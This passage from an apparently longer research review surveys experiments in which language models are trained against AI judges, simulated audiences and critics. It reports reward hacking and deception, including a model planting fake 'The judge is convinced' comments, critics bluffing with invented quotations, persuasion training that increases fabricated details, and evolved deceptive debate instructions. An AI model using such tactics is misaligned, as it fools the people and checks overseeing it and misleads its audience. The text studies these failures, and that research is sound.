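The second and last rows test the gap idea. The 3-billion judge is further ahead of the 0.5-billion model than the 7-billion judge is of the 1.5-billion model, so it should have taken at least as long to be half fooled, but it was half fooled 3.5 times sooner. The first and fifth rows point the same way. Across all 12 pairings, though, Wang can't statistically separate the two explanations, partly because the gap itself depends on the judge's ability.

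The evidence on how far hacking goes is clearer. Better judges ended up less fooled (a correlation of −0.69), and within each family the larger judge did better. But judges of similar size varied widely across families, with those of 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families ending up 37%, 67% and 85% fooled. Even the best of them accepted a solution that worked out three numbers correctly but then added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

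Wang also rewarded the models for correct answers. This raised the larger model's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge caused its lack of progress. The smaller model gained only 2.2 points, which could be chance, so it may simply have been slow to learn. The only judge smaller than the model it judged solved the problems about as well as that model did, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the judge is clearly weaker. However, Google DeepMind researchers who trained a model against a weaker judge also found that weakening the judge further sped up the hacking.

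### Buyers, voters and readers

Unlike a maths problem with one right answer, a sales pitch can please its audience in many ways. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed them to stay faithful to the source.

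El and Zou used GPT-4o mini to simulate 20 audience members, each with a short biography. Each member read two messages and chose one. El and Zou then used these responses to train models in two ways. Rejection fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback also trains it to predict what each audience member thought of both messages.

The trained models beat their untrained versions in between 50% and 58% of contests. GPT-4o then looked for harmful content. The table shows how often it found some, with the results of rejection fine-tuning first and text feedback second:

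| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43%, 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41%, 2.60% |
| Populist language in campaigns | 26.69% | 30.01%, 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45%, 24.97% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70% | 6.97%, 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41%, 6.41% |
| Encouraging unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% | 1.69%, 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24%, 1.37% |
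| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% | 3.97%, 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64%, 5.53% |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, which sound larger than the absolute ones. Their "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's increase from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches in every thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and its figures for the untrained Llama ranged from 1.76% to 2.54%, so this increase may be noise. Disinformation in Qwen's posts rose 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is far too much to be noise. But disinformation in Llama's posts fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, while those posts also became more popular. El and Zou's summary also pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in votes with Qwen's rises in disinformation and populism.

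"Disinformation" here means any number that wasn't in the source, so it would include true figures the model remembered and exclude false statements without numbers. El and Zou also repeated the training with audience members described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Populist language again increased in all four cases, but disinformation in campaigns didn't change on average.

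Real people also preferred the results, at least in sales, where 38 people chose Llama's pitches from after training over those from before it 56.2% of the time.

The audience never saw the source texts, which probably explains much of what happened. Before training, one pitch for a watch case didn't mention the case's material. After training on text feedback, the pitch described "soft and flexible silicone", although the product description doesn't mention silicone. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of at least 78. A reader who sees only the two messages can't tell which details are invented, and the more detailed message looks more useful. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish some inventions because they have outside knowledge.

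If audiences like details but can't check them, training on their approval may not affect every model the same way. The effect depends on whether a model's winning messages contain more invented figures than its losing ones. That may be why disinformation in posts rose for Qwen and fell for Llama.

### Are false claims more persuasive?

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied real audiences on a much larger scale. They had 76,977 adults in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and compared their opinions afterwards with those of people who had no such conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A model with web search rated 81% of the 466,769 claims it checked as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers.

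Most of the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In one, a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations predicted how far a reply would change someone's mind. The persuading model wrote at least 12 versions of each reply and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. With Llama models, this shifted opinions by a further 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

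Telling the model to present plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight written strategies. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also reduced the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% under the other strategies to 62%.

Persuasion and accuracy didn't always conflict. Training Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate and no less persuasive. Among models given the same chat training, larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate.

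To see whether falsehood itself persuades, suppose a speaker makes $n$ claims, of which $f$ are false, and shifts the audience's opinion by

$$\text{shift} = a + bn + cf.$$

Each true claim then adds $b$ and each false one adds $b + c$. If $c$ is above zero, false claims persuade better than true ones, and training on approval selects for them directly. If $c$ is zero, both persuade equally well, and false claims will spread whenever they are easier to produce. The audience protects itself only if $c$ is negative enough to cancel $b$.

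Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to the averages for their experimental conditions, and $c$ was not significantly above zero in any of their three studies. They also told one large Llama model to use made-up information. It became 0.7 points less persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance. This second test is weak, because the instruction raised the model's share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points.

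So false claims seem to have no special power to persuade, but they can still do harm, because a false claim that adds $b$ helps the speaker as much as a true one.

### Winning by volume

The models seem to have been persuasive because they made so many claims. In the 500 conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues predicted would be most persuasive, the models made an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. Across all conversations, the averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That works out to roughly 15 or 16 accurate claims and six or seven inaccurate ones in each of the 500 conversations, compared with about five accurate and one inaccurate overall.

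A later experiment tested this explanation by slowing the AI down. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI models against people, including 56 elite competitive debaters who had helped choose the issues, prepared for hours and could win cash bonuses. The models still shifted opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the models wrote 294 words in under a second.

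The researchers then made the models write messages about as long as the debaters' and wait about as long before sending them. The models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from about 37, and lost their advantage over debaters who'd had further coaching. People's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points, nearly twice as much as their ratings of enjoyment.

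Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. If listeners had been discounting false claims, the number of accurate claims should have been the better predictor. Listeners also showed almost no sign of noticing inaccuracy, as the share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with the listener's feeling that the speaker had lied or made things up. The listeners were paid participants in a text chat who lost nothing by being wrong about a policy and had nobody to point out the errors.

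The number of claims is the best-supported explanation, but it isn't proven. Slowing the models also gave listeners more time to think of objections and shortened the messages, although the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did. After coaching, the debaters made about 50% more claims but gained only 1.0 point in persuasiveness, which could be chance. If the number of claims does matter, nobody knows why. Listeners may add up the claims, treat a long list as a sign of a strong case, or be more likely to hear the one argument that suits them.

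### Why false claims come along

If audiences reward the number of claims, a speaker gains by making more of them, even after running out of facts it is sure of. Suppose a model knows eight solid facts for a policy but makes 20 claims. If half of the other 12 are wrong, 30% of its claims will be false, even though nobody rewarded it for being wrong. Language models may also be especially prone to argue this way. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) found appeals to logic in 68.9% of models' turns in simulated everyday conversations where nobody had asked them to persuade, compared with 22.6% of popular Reddit replies on the same topics.

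In political conversation, then, falsehood seems to be mostly a by-product of selecting for volume. The maths experiments fit a similar explanation, since the judge rewarded answers that looked right and the model often couldn't produce correct ones. Accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges, but they accepted nearly every answer, so the reward did little to preserve accuracy.

Falsehood could still directly benefit a speaker when the truth counts against them. Most political positions have some true facts in their favour, so a model can usually find something honest to add. But a seller whose product has a serious fault can't honestly answer a question about that fault without risking the sale. We most expect $c$ to be positive in such cases, but none of these experiments isolates them.

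There is also some evidence of outright deception. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning and rewarded only for how far they shifted beliefs. Their misaligned behaviour increased substantially, and the paper attributes their fabrications partly to deception and partly to hallucination (false statements made without intent to mislead). But when the researchers combined explicit guidance on strategy, a better starting model and a reward that also took account of how the model persuaded, the models became both better behaved and more persuasive. That would be surprising if their success had depended on the false claims. If $c$ is zero, replacing a false claim with a true one doesn't make the speaker less persuasive, though finding the true one takes effort.

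## Whether training against an opponent restores the link to truth

An opponent can protect a judge by pointing out the speaker's mistakes. But if developers reward the opponent for winning, it too may learn to fool the judge, in favor of the opposite conclusion.

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, found the first sign that such training can help. An earlier attempt, which Ansh Radhakrishnan described in a 2023 Anthropic update, hadn't clearly made judges more accurate. In the 2024 study, two copies of an eight-billion-parameter model defended opposite answers to a question about a story, and the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Each time the model spoke, it wrote two speeches. A program continued the debate from each one, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the speaker's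 side, whether or not that side was correct.

Self-play made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a lone consultant against the same judge made the consultant more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

The debaters learned to show more evidence, almost doubling the number of quoted words in their speeches. The consultants quoted fewer words than before, though that drop was barely significant, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speeches had already appeared in their first. The debaters' progress also carried over to a judge they hadn't trained against. Their win rates under the two judges had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for the consultants, so the consultants seem to have learned what worked on one judge.

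Replying to the opponent seems to have mattered little. The judge was right 68% of the time with one consultant, 72% when the researchers averaged its verdicts on two consultants who argued for different answers, and 75% when it read both consultants' speeches together. Letting the speakers answer each other in a debate raised this only to 77%, and the judge was just as accurate in debates too short for any reply as in longer ones. The judge mostly gained from seeing the evidence for both answers, whereas Irving and colleagues expected debate to work because refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

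The researchers also chose which answer each debater defended, so their experiment can't show whether training against an opponent teaches a model to give better answers.

### A critic during training

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which the model chose its own answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where a model supplies the reward. One model played two roles, Alice and Bob. As Alice, it solved a competition maths problem and explained its solution, which it then criticised as Bob. A smaller model voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she got a reward of 0.75 and Bob got 0.25.

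The judge stayed fixed during training and was not given the correct answers. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems by itself, and the model in training soon passed that level. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues also trained the same model to satisfy the judge without a critic and, separately, with a verifiable reward. The table gives each method's highest accuracy on problems outside the training data.

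| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.63% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.74% |
| Check against the correct answer | 77.30% |

The critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the verifiable reward:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 0.45.$$

This fraction is uncertain because Kenton and colleagues ran the verifiable reward only once, and the lower end of their estimate for it is 75.85%. If that were the true figure, the critic would have closed 66% of the gap. They also treated several attempts at the same problem as independent, which they acknowledge overstates how sure we can be that the critic helped at all.

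The two-point gain is small and matters less than what happened after accuracy peaked. Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic, but without one it fell while her reward kept rising. A developer without correct answers to check against can't tell when to stop training, so a method that keeps accuracy near its peak is much safer to use.

The comparison wasn't quite even. To keep two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter, and only half of each batch trained Alice. A model that learns more slowly also takes longer to learn to fool a judge. But slower learning probably isn't the whole explanation, because Alice had stopped clearly improving against Bob about 40% of the way through training, and her accuracy held up afterwards.

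### What Alice and Bob learned

On her own, Alice learned to add comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob, such as "The judge is convinced", which she wrote for a weaker judge. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. She also wrote in an authoritative tone, relied on shortcuts and sometimes declared that a problem was flawed. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, so Alice had affected how carefully it checked as well as what it concluded.

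With Bob in the game, Alice still took shortcuts but didn't develop the same tricks. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped and claims she hadn't justified, and the judge found this convincing. He also learned to nitpick, for instance by complaining that a problem didn't say whether its numbers were real or complex. Nitpicking won him some votes but rarely a majority.

Kenton and colleagues told Bob to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. He often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because he received more reward when the judge voted against Alice. When they instead told him to attack from the start, he ended up behaving the same way.

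Instructing Alice to give wrong answers had no lasting effect either. She followed the instructions at first, and once wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer" where the judge could see it. Training then brought her accuracy back to roughly its usual peak, with or without a critic, because correct solutions still earned more reward. This was an easy test, since she had no established habit of deception to unlearn.

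In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that Bob may lie. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob's job is to improve that answer. But Alice and Bob are the same model, so training that makes Bob bluff also changes the parameters Alice uses. The experiment didn't test whether his habits spread to other tasks.

Kenton and colleagues also had to set a word limit on Bob's critiques. In early experiments without one, the critiques grew much longer and Bob won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Accuracy then collapsed. If Bob defeats every solution, Alice gets no more reward for a correct solution than for a wrong one.

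Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, though at 150 words Bob was already using bold type and more aggressive language. But a critic with only 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to fool the judge unless developers restrict the players in some way.

Bob behaved worse in front of a weaker judge. Kenton and colleagues turned off the judge's private reasoning and kept its replies under 50 words, which left it little chance of solving the problems itself. Bob then mostly bluffed, making up quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the problem.

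Letting Alice reply made this judge more reliable, and her accuracy was nearly as high as with the normal judge and no reply. Her replies helped even though she filled them with capital letters and accusations. In early experiments with the normal judge, a reply had made no difference. So refutation may be most useful when the critic is bluffing and the judge can't detect the bluff alone.

### When answers improve but the judge gets worse

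Kenton and colleagues compare their experiment with a similar one that another team ran at about the same time, using easier maths problems. In the other team's experiment, the model's answers improved, and when the judge was weak, they improved more with a critic than without one. But the critic learned to make harsh, baseless attacks, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. When the critic could speak twice, it learned to call a solution correct at first and then denounce it in the final turn, when nobody could answer.

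It may seem odd that a judge who is getting worse can still teach a model to give better answers. Suppose 80% of a model's solutions are correct, and after hearing the critic, the judge accepts 30% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The judge is then right about only

$$0.8\times0.3+0.2\times0.9=42\%$$

of the solutions. But the average reward is 0.26, so a correct solution still earns 0.04 more than average and a wrong one earns 0.16 less. Training therefore makes correct solutions more common. It stops doing so only when the judge accepts both kinds equally often, as happens when the critic always wins.

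Bob's tight word limit and a judge that could reason at length probably help explain why Bob mostly didn't corrupt the judge, whereas this critic did. Having the last word can't explain the difference, because both had it in the simplest version of the game.

Kenton and colleagues also point out that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems. If 95% of the solutions are correct, an honest critic can win only 5% of the time, and almost any further reward has to come from attacking correct solutions. If 70% are correct, a critic can earn much more by finding real mistakes.

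### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied a cheaper substitute for training. Its researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored every pair. They could then favour the solutions that scored best, the critiques that did most damage, or both. Taken to its limit, this procedure picks the solution that best survives its worst critique:

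$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c),$$

where $J(a,c)$ is the judge's confidence in solution $a$ after reading critique $c$.

The experiment used 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Adding a critic generally led to more accurate choices than relying on the judge's opinion of the solution alone. But choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no difference. Letting the solver reply helped with programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs.

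According to a follow-up comment on the group's post, extra critiques may have helped mainly through averaging. A single critique may mislead the judge, but the average score over many critiques is less noisy. If that is right, the improvement came more from pooling critiques than from the critics acting as opponents.

Kenton and colleagues got a different result in their early experiments, where critics that didn't train alongside Alice worked no better than no critic. The difference may come from how strongly the solver was optimized to beat the critics. Choosing from 50 existing solutions can't produce a new trick or a habit that works on every problem, but a model in training can keep searching until it finds what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's sample was also too small to rule out a modest benefit from better critiques.

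Choosing stronger critiques helped on five of the ten programming problems. On those five, the critics could sometimes find an input that made a program fail. On one problem where choosing stronger critiques hurt, even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input. This fits the earlier evidence that a judge benefits most from reasons it can check.

But the judge doesn't always check them. In one of the group's examples, a program uses a wrong formula for a random walk. In a simple case, a walker starts at the middle of three points in a row and keeps moving to a neighbouring point at random. The walker reaches one end in one step. Each two-step trip through the middle then has an even chance of ending at the other end, so getting there takes four more steps on average. Reaching both ends therefore takes 5 steps on average, but the program's formula gives 6.

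One critic calculated 6, found no fault in this case, and left the judge 59% confident in the program. Another calculated 4 and said the formula was wrong, and the judge's confidence fell to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents the second critique as a successful counterexample. The critique correctly rejected the formula, but its arithmetic was also wrong, and the judge apparently didn't notice.

### Paying a critic to be right

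These critics all get a higher reward when the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Developers could instead reward a critic for being right, at least on problems where they know the answers. Kenton and colleagues tried this with Bob while keeping Alice fixed. When Bob only had to say whether her solution was correct, he learned to do it reasonably well. When he had to convince the judge of the truth, which sometimes meant defending Alice's solution, he improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too erratic for Bob to learn from or too hard to change by argument, and a critic's knowledge is of limited use if the judge doesn't respond to it.

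Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, reward an auditor for catching mistakes and penalise it for false alarms. This removes the incentive to attack everything, but creates another problem. Suppose the auditor earns $c$ for catching a wrong answer, loses $m$ for a false alarm and pays $k$ for each audit. If a share $a$ of the answers is correct and it can't tell which ones, auditing pays only when

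$$(1-a)c-am-k>0, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad a<\frac{c-k}{c+m}.$$

With $c=1$, $m=0.5$ and $k=0.1$, the auditor does better to stop checking once more than 60% of the answers are correct. The solver can then again make mistakes undetected.

Agarwal and colleagues therefore adjust the rewards during training. In a seven-billion-parameter model that wrote programs, they cut hallucinations by up to 52% compared with their best alternatives. However, their basic model assumes that an audit reveals whether the answer was wrong. A developer who had to rely on a fallible judge would also reward the auditor for false alarms that the judge believed.

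Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tested prover-estimator debate, a more elaborate scheme that Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. They penalised the estimator for inaccurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers. Stronger models checked the final, smallest claims. The players still settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed nothing useful.

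Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the theory rewards and what models can learn through training. They may be right, but their model had only one billion parameters, and the stories it was given often ran to several thousand words. Even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The result shows that good incentives aren't enough for players this weak, but it is little evidence of how stronger ones would do.

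### Does competing to persuade improve reasoning?

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) makes the bolder claim that competing to persuade fosters more transferable reasoning than cooperating to find the truth. Its method, DebateQD, evolves the instructions that tell models how to argue and leaves the models themselves unchanged. It starts with 35 instructions in seven families, including rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception (one deceptive instruction is just "You lie"). In each of 20 generations, the instructions compete, the method discards the worse half of nearly every family, and a model writes new variants of the survivors.

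Reedi and colleagues compared two rewards under the same debate rules, using questions about stories that the judge couldn't read. In one version, they scored an instruction on whether it won debates, regardless of whether its side was true. In the other, they scored a pair of instructions on whether the judge chose the right answer.

They then compared the judge's accuracy on the questions used during evolution with its accuracy on new ones. The difference is the generalisation gap, and a large positive gap means a strategy did much worse on new questions. The table gives the gaps in percentage points, with instructions selected for winning first and those selected for judge accuracy second. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

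| Questions in each set | 7 | 32 | 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2.27, 11.67 | 1.52, 3.33 | −7.11, 2.59 |
| 5 | −2.77, 4.67 | −1.92, 0.00 | −2.27, −6.00 |
| 10 | −1.08, 4.75 | 0.04, 2.45 | −0.71, 2.33 |
| 100 | −0.37, 0.22 | −0.29, −1.90 | −0.41, 2.77 |

Selecting for winning gave the smaller gap in 10 of the 12 conditions. It had no advantage with the 32-billion-parameter model and 100 questions, or with the 72-billion-parameter model and five questions. The largest difference, 13.94 points, came from the smallest model and three questions.

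A lower gap isn't always better, though. A gap of −7.11 means that the new questions were easier, which isn't evidence that the strategy is good. With the 32-billion model and five questions, selecting for judge accuracy gave a gap of zero, but this counted as a loss because the other gap was negative.

Each of the three questions makes up a third of the score. Reedi and colleagues estimated their uncertainty by resampling the strategies, which doesn't account for how the results might differ with other questions.

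Selection alone can also produce a gap. If 35 equally good strategies each have a 70% chance of leading the judge to the right answer on any question, about 12 of them will get three out of three right by luck. If we keep the 15 most accurate, their average score is about 93%, but they'll fall back to 70% on new questions, a gap of 23 points. If we keep 15 for a reason unrelated to accuracy, we expect no gap. Selecting for judge accuracy on a few questions favors lucky strategies, which would explain why the largest gap appeared where there were fewest questions.

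Accuracy on new questions is a fairer test, and Reedi and colleagues report that strategies selected for winning often matched or beat the others on it. This is encouraging because the competition to win didn't use the correct answers. But the reward wasn't quite the only difference between the two versions, since the model that wrote new instructions was told to make them more persuasive in one and more truth-seeking in the other.

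In one run, instructions that won more debates also made the judge more accurate on new questions, with a correlation of 0.89. That figure includes a family of instructions that the researchers deliberately kept bad, which strengthens the correlation because bad instructions both lose debates and inform the judge poorly.

Reedi and colleagues explain their results by citing Mercier and Sperber and arguing that a persuader has to give reasons, whereas a model rewarded for truth can just state the answer. But this doesn't hold in their experiment, because the judge hasn't read the story and needs reasons in both versions.

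Kenton and colleagues' results suggest another possible explanation. A habit can carry over well to new questions because it works on the judge whatever the question, even if it isn't good reasoning. The reward their model earned from a judge fell less on new problems than a verifiable reward did. They suspect that a judge's weaknesses are much the same across problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. DebateQD measured the judge's accuracy instead of the reward, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

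The best-documented run with the smallest model and 100 questions gives some reason to worry about this. Rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. In another run, successful deceptive instructions told the debater to pose as the leading authority on the subject and to stress that experts agreed. The judge saw only the debate, so it couldn't independently check such claims. Reedi and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't use persuasion as the only reward.

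## Reasoning rewarded for checked outcomes, and whether it carries over

When a program grades a model by comparing its final answer with the correct one, the model has no judge to persuade, so a confident tone or a long list of claims earns no reward. Training can then strengthen only habits that help the model get answers right or that happen to accompany right answers. It is less clear whether those habits still lead to true answers on questions that no program can check.

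### Arguing with oneself

In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A correct answer earned 90% of the reward and the right format earned the other 10%. Over 250 training steps, accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%.

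The reward did not depend on how the model wrote out its working, but the working still changed. At step 40 the model went through combinations mechanically. By step 120 it called itself "we" and wrote remarks such as "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers". It asked and answered more of its own questions and contradicted itself more often. It also changed its approach more often until about step 160, then less often as it needed fewer attempts.

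Much larger models show a similar contrast. Kim and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning, with DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model built on the same base. Across 8,262 problems, and after controlling for length, R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than V3's to contain a question that the model then answered, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective.

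They also tested whether a conversational form speeds up learning. Before reinforcement learning, they trained some copies of a model on invented dialogues in which several characters solve a problem together, and others on monologues that solve the same problems. These are the accuracies on Countdown afterwards:

| Model (three billion parameters) | Training step | Dialogues first | Monologues first |
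|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 40 | 38% | 28% |
| Llama | 70 | 11% | 5% |
| Llama | 150 | 40% | 18% |

A copy of Qwen with neither kind of preparation eventually caught up with the one trained on dialogues, so for Qwen the dialogues mainly saved time. Models trained on Countdown dialogues also learned faster than unprepared ones when next trained to tell true political headlines from invented ones, a very different task whose answers can also be checked.

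In another experiment, Kim and colleagues found a pattern of activity in an eight-billion-parameter model that accompanies expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Strengthening the pattern raised accuracy on Countdown from 27.1% to 54.8%, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8%.

Kim and colleagues call this a "society of thought", but the evidence for a society is weaker than the evidence for a useful habit. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled the reasoning. Under its instructions, "Wait, that can't be right" counts as a conflict between perspectives, and trying something and reporting the result can count as a question and an answer. One person solving a puzzle by trial and error on scrap paper would write much the same.

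Gemini's ratings agreed fairly well with a human rater's. In transcripts of real debates with the names removed, it also attributed 82% of the words to the correct speaker when there were two speakers and 69% when there were four. But those debates actually had several speakers, so these results don't show that a model's reasoning does too.

Countdown also suits trial and error. Strengthening the surprise pattern made the model check its results more often, and the dialogues may have helped simply because they contained more failed attempts and corrections than the monologues.

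Models that earn reward only for accuracy learn to doubt their first attempts, as the classical account predicts for reasoning shaped by success in action. Trouche and colleagues saw the opposite in people, who mostly stuck to their first answers when they had to justify them.

The result is also relevant to Mercier and Sperber's doubt that a tool for private thought would work like a conversation. Nobody designed this model to converse with itself, but a reward for private success strengthened the habit. However, the model had already been trained on an enormous amount of human conversation, so its private reasoning may have taken its form from arguments between people.

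### Critics with an answer key

The critics in Kenton and colleagues' experiments learned to nitpick and bluff because a judge decided their reward. Pulici, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MADA-RL*, used an answer key instead. Three copies of a small model, the generators, each solve a maths problem. Three other copies, the critics, read those solutions and give answers of their own. The main part of a critic's score is

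$$2\,(R-\bar g),$$

where $R$ is 1 if the critic is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\bar g$ is the share of generators that were right. (A smaller part favours short solutions.) A critic that is right when all three generators are wrong scores 2. One that is right when they are all right scores 0, and one that is wrong when they are all right scores −2.

The generators finish their work before the critics start training, so a critic can't gain by discrediting that work. Being right is always worth two points more than being wrong. This removes the incentive that led the critic in Kenton and colleagues' work to attack correct solutions.

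Average accuracy on five sets of maths problems rose slightly, from 39.9% to 41.9%. Two other versions of the same model, which their developers had trained on much more data, reached 43.1% and 44.3%. Pulici and colleagues call their method debate, but say they are not claiming that the models argue with or persuade one another. The critics read several attempts and try to improve on them.

A model also has to know when to ignore criticism. One large model, Qwen3-max, became less accurate on biology questions after its answers received critical feedback, falling from 51.16% to 48.84%. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ReCrit*, trained smaller models to respond better. The model answered a science question and received a stock message that disputed the answer, supported it or asked for a check. It then answered again, and its reward depended on both answers:

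| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1.0 |
| Right | Right | 0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

The program chose the messages at random, so their tone did not indicate whether the first answer was right. Accuracy after the message rose from 38.15% to 51.49% for a model with four billion parameters, and from 45.40% to 55.59% for one with nine billion. Rewarding only the correctness of the second answer gave little improvement.

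These rewards build in a mild preference for standing firm. Suppose a question has two options and the model's first answer has probability $p$ of being right. Switching pays better than keeping it when

$$(1-p)-p > 0.6p-0.1(1-p), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p<\tfrac{1.1}{2.7}\approx 0.41.$$

A reward for accuracy alone would favour switching whenever $p$ is below 0.5. So there is a small bias towards the first answer here, which may help offset models' tendency to give up correct answers under criticism.

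The table also gives a model a higher reward for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right twice. Xu and colleagues train mainly on the second response, which should remove most of the incentive to get the first one wrong deliberately.

This training teaches a model to re-examine its own answer under pressure. But because the pressure comes from a stock message rather than an argument, the experiment doesn't test whether the model can tell a good objection from a clever bad one.

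### When bluffing pays

Games also provide a reward that doesn't depend on a judge, because the rules determine who wins. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the model, so the game doesn't become too easy. *SPIRAL* (2025) uses self-play on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and according to its full title, this "incentivizes reasoning".

Different games should encourage different kinds of reasoning. In noughts and crosses, both players see the whole board, so there is nothing to lie about. A player can improve only by working out the consequences of moves more accurately. Many card games are different, as a very small version of poker shows.

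Ann and Ben each put \$1 in the pot. Ben holds a king, and Ann is equally likely to hold an ace or a queen. Ann can bet another \$1. If she does, Ben can either give up the pot or match her bet. If he matches it, or if Ann doesn't bet, the higher card wins the pot.

Suppose Ann bets only when she has the ace. Ben soon learns to give up whenever she bets, so she takes the \$2 pot half the time, or \$1 on average. Now suppose she also bets with one queen in three. For every bet with a queen there are three with an ace, so if Ben matches them all, he loses \$1 three times and gains \$3 once. He can no longer profit from either policy, and Ann takes an average of

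$$\$2 \times \left(\tfrac12+\tfrac16\right) \approx \$1.33,$$

whether he gives up or matches. Bluffing is part of playing this game well, and a model that learned to do it wouldn't be exploiting any flaw in the scoring.

But the game rewards Ann for misleading Ben, not for being mistaken herself. If she convinced herself that every queen was an ace, she would bet every time. Ben would learn to match every bet, and her average would fall back to \$1. The kind of self-deception von Hippel and Trivers describe could help her only if Ben could read her face. Games like this therefore favour players who reason accurately in private and make misleading moves in public, as long as their opponents can't see the reasoning.

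In social deduction games such as Werewolf, players bluff in words. A few players secretly belong to a hostile team, and everyone discusses whom to vote out. The rules decide who wins, but the result depends on votes, so the players also judge one another. Werewolves have to persuade the others of something false, while villagers have to find out the truth before they can persuade the others of it.

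If a model plays both roles against copies of itself, the reward favours both lying and detecting lies. This is closer to the arms race Mercier and Sperber describe than training against a fixed judge is, because villagers who believe a lie lose the game. But this doesn't make honesty the best policy for villagers. A villager who correctly suspects another player may win more votes by claiming to have seen something than by admitting the suspicion is a guess.

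A common goal doesn't guarantee honesty either. *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) put agents running on GPT-5.4 in a simulated settlement, where they gathered resources and could write to each other freely. Their instructions never mentioned deception or strategy. When all the agents had compatible goals, 28.65% of their messages were deceptive, compared with 21.65% for agents with competing goals and 19.31% for a mixture.

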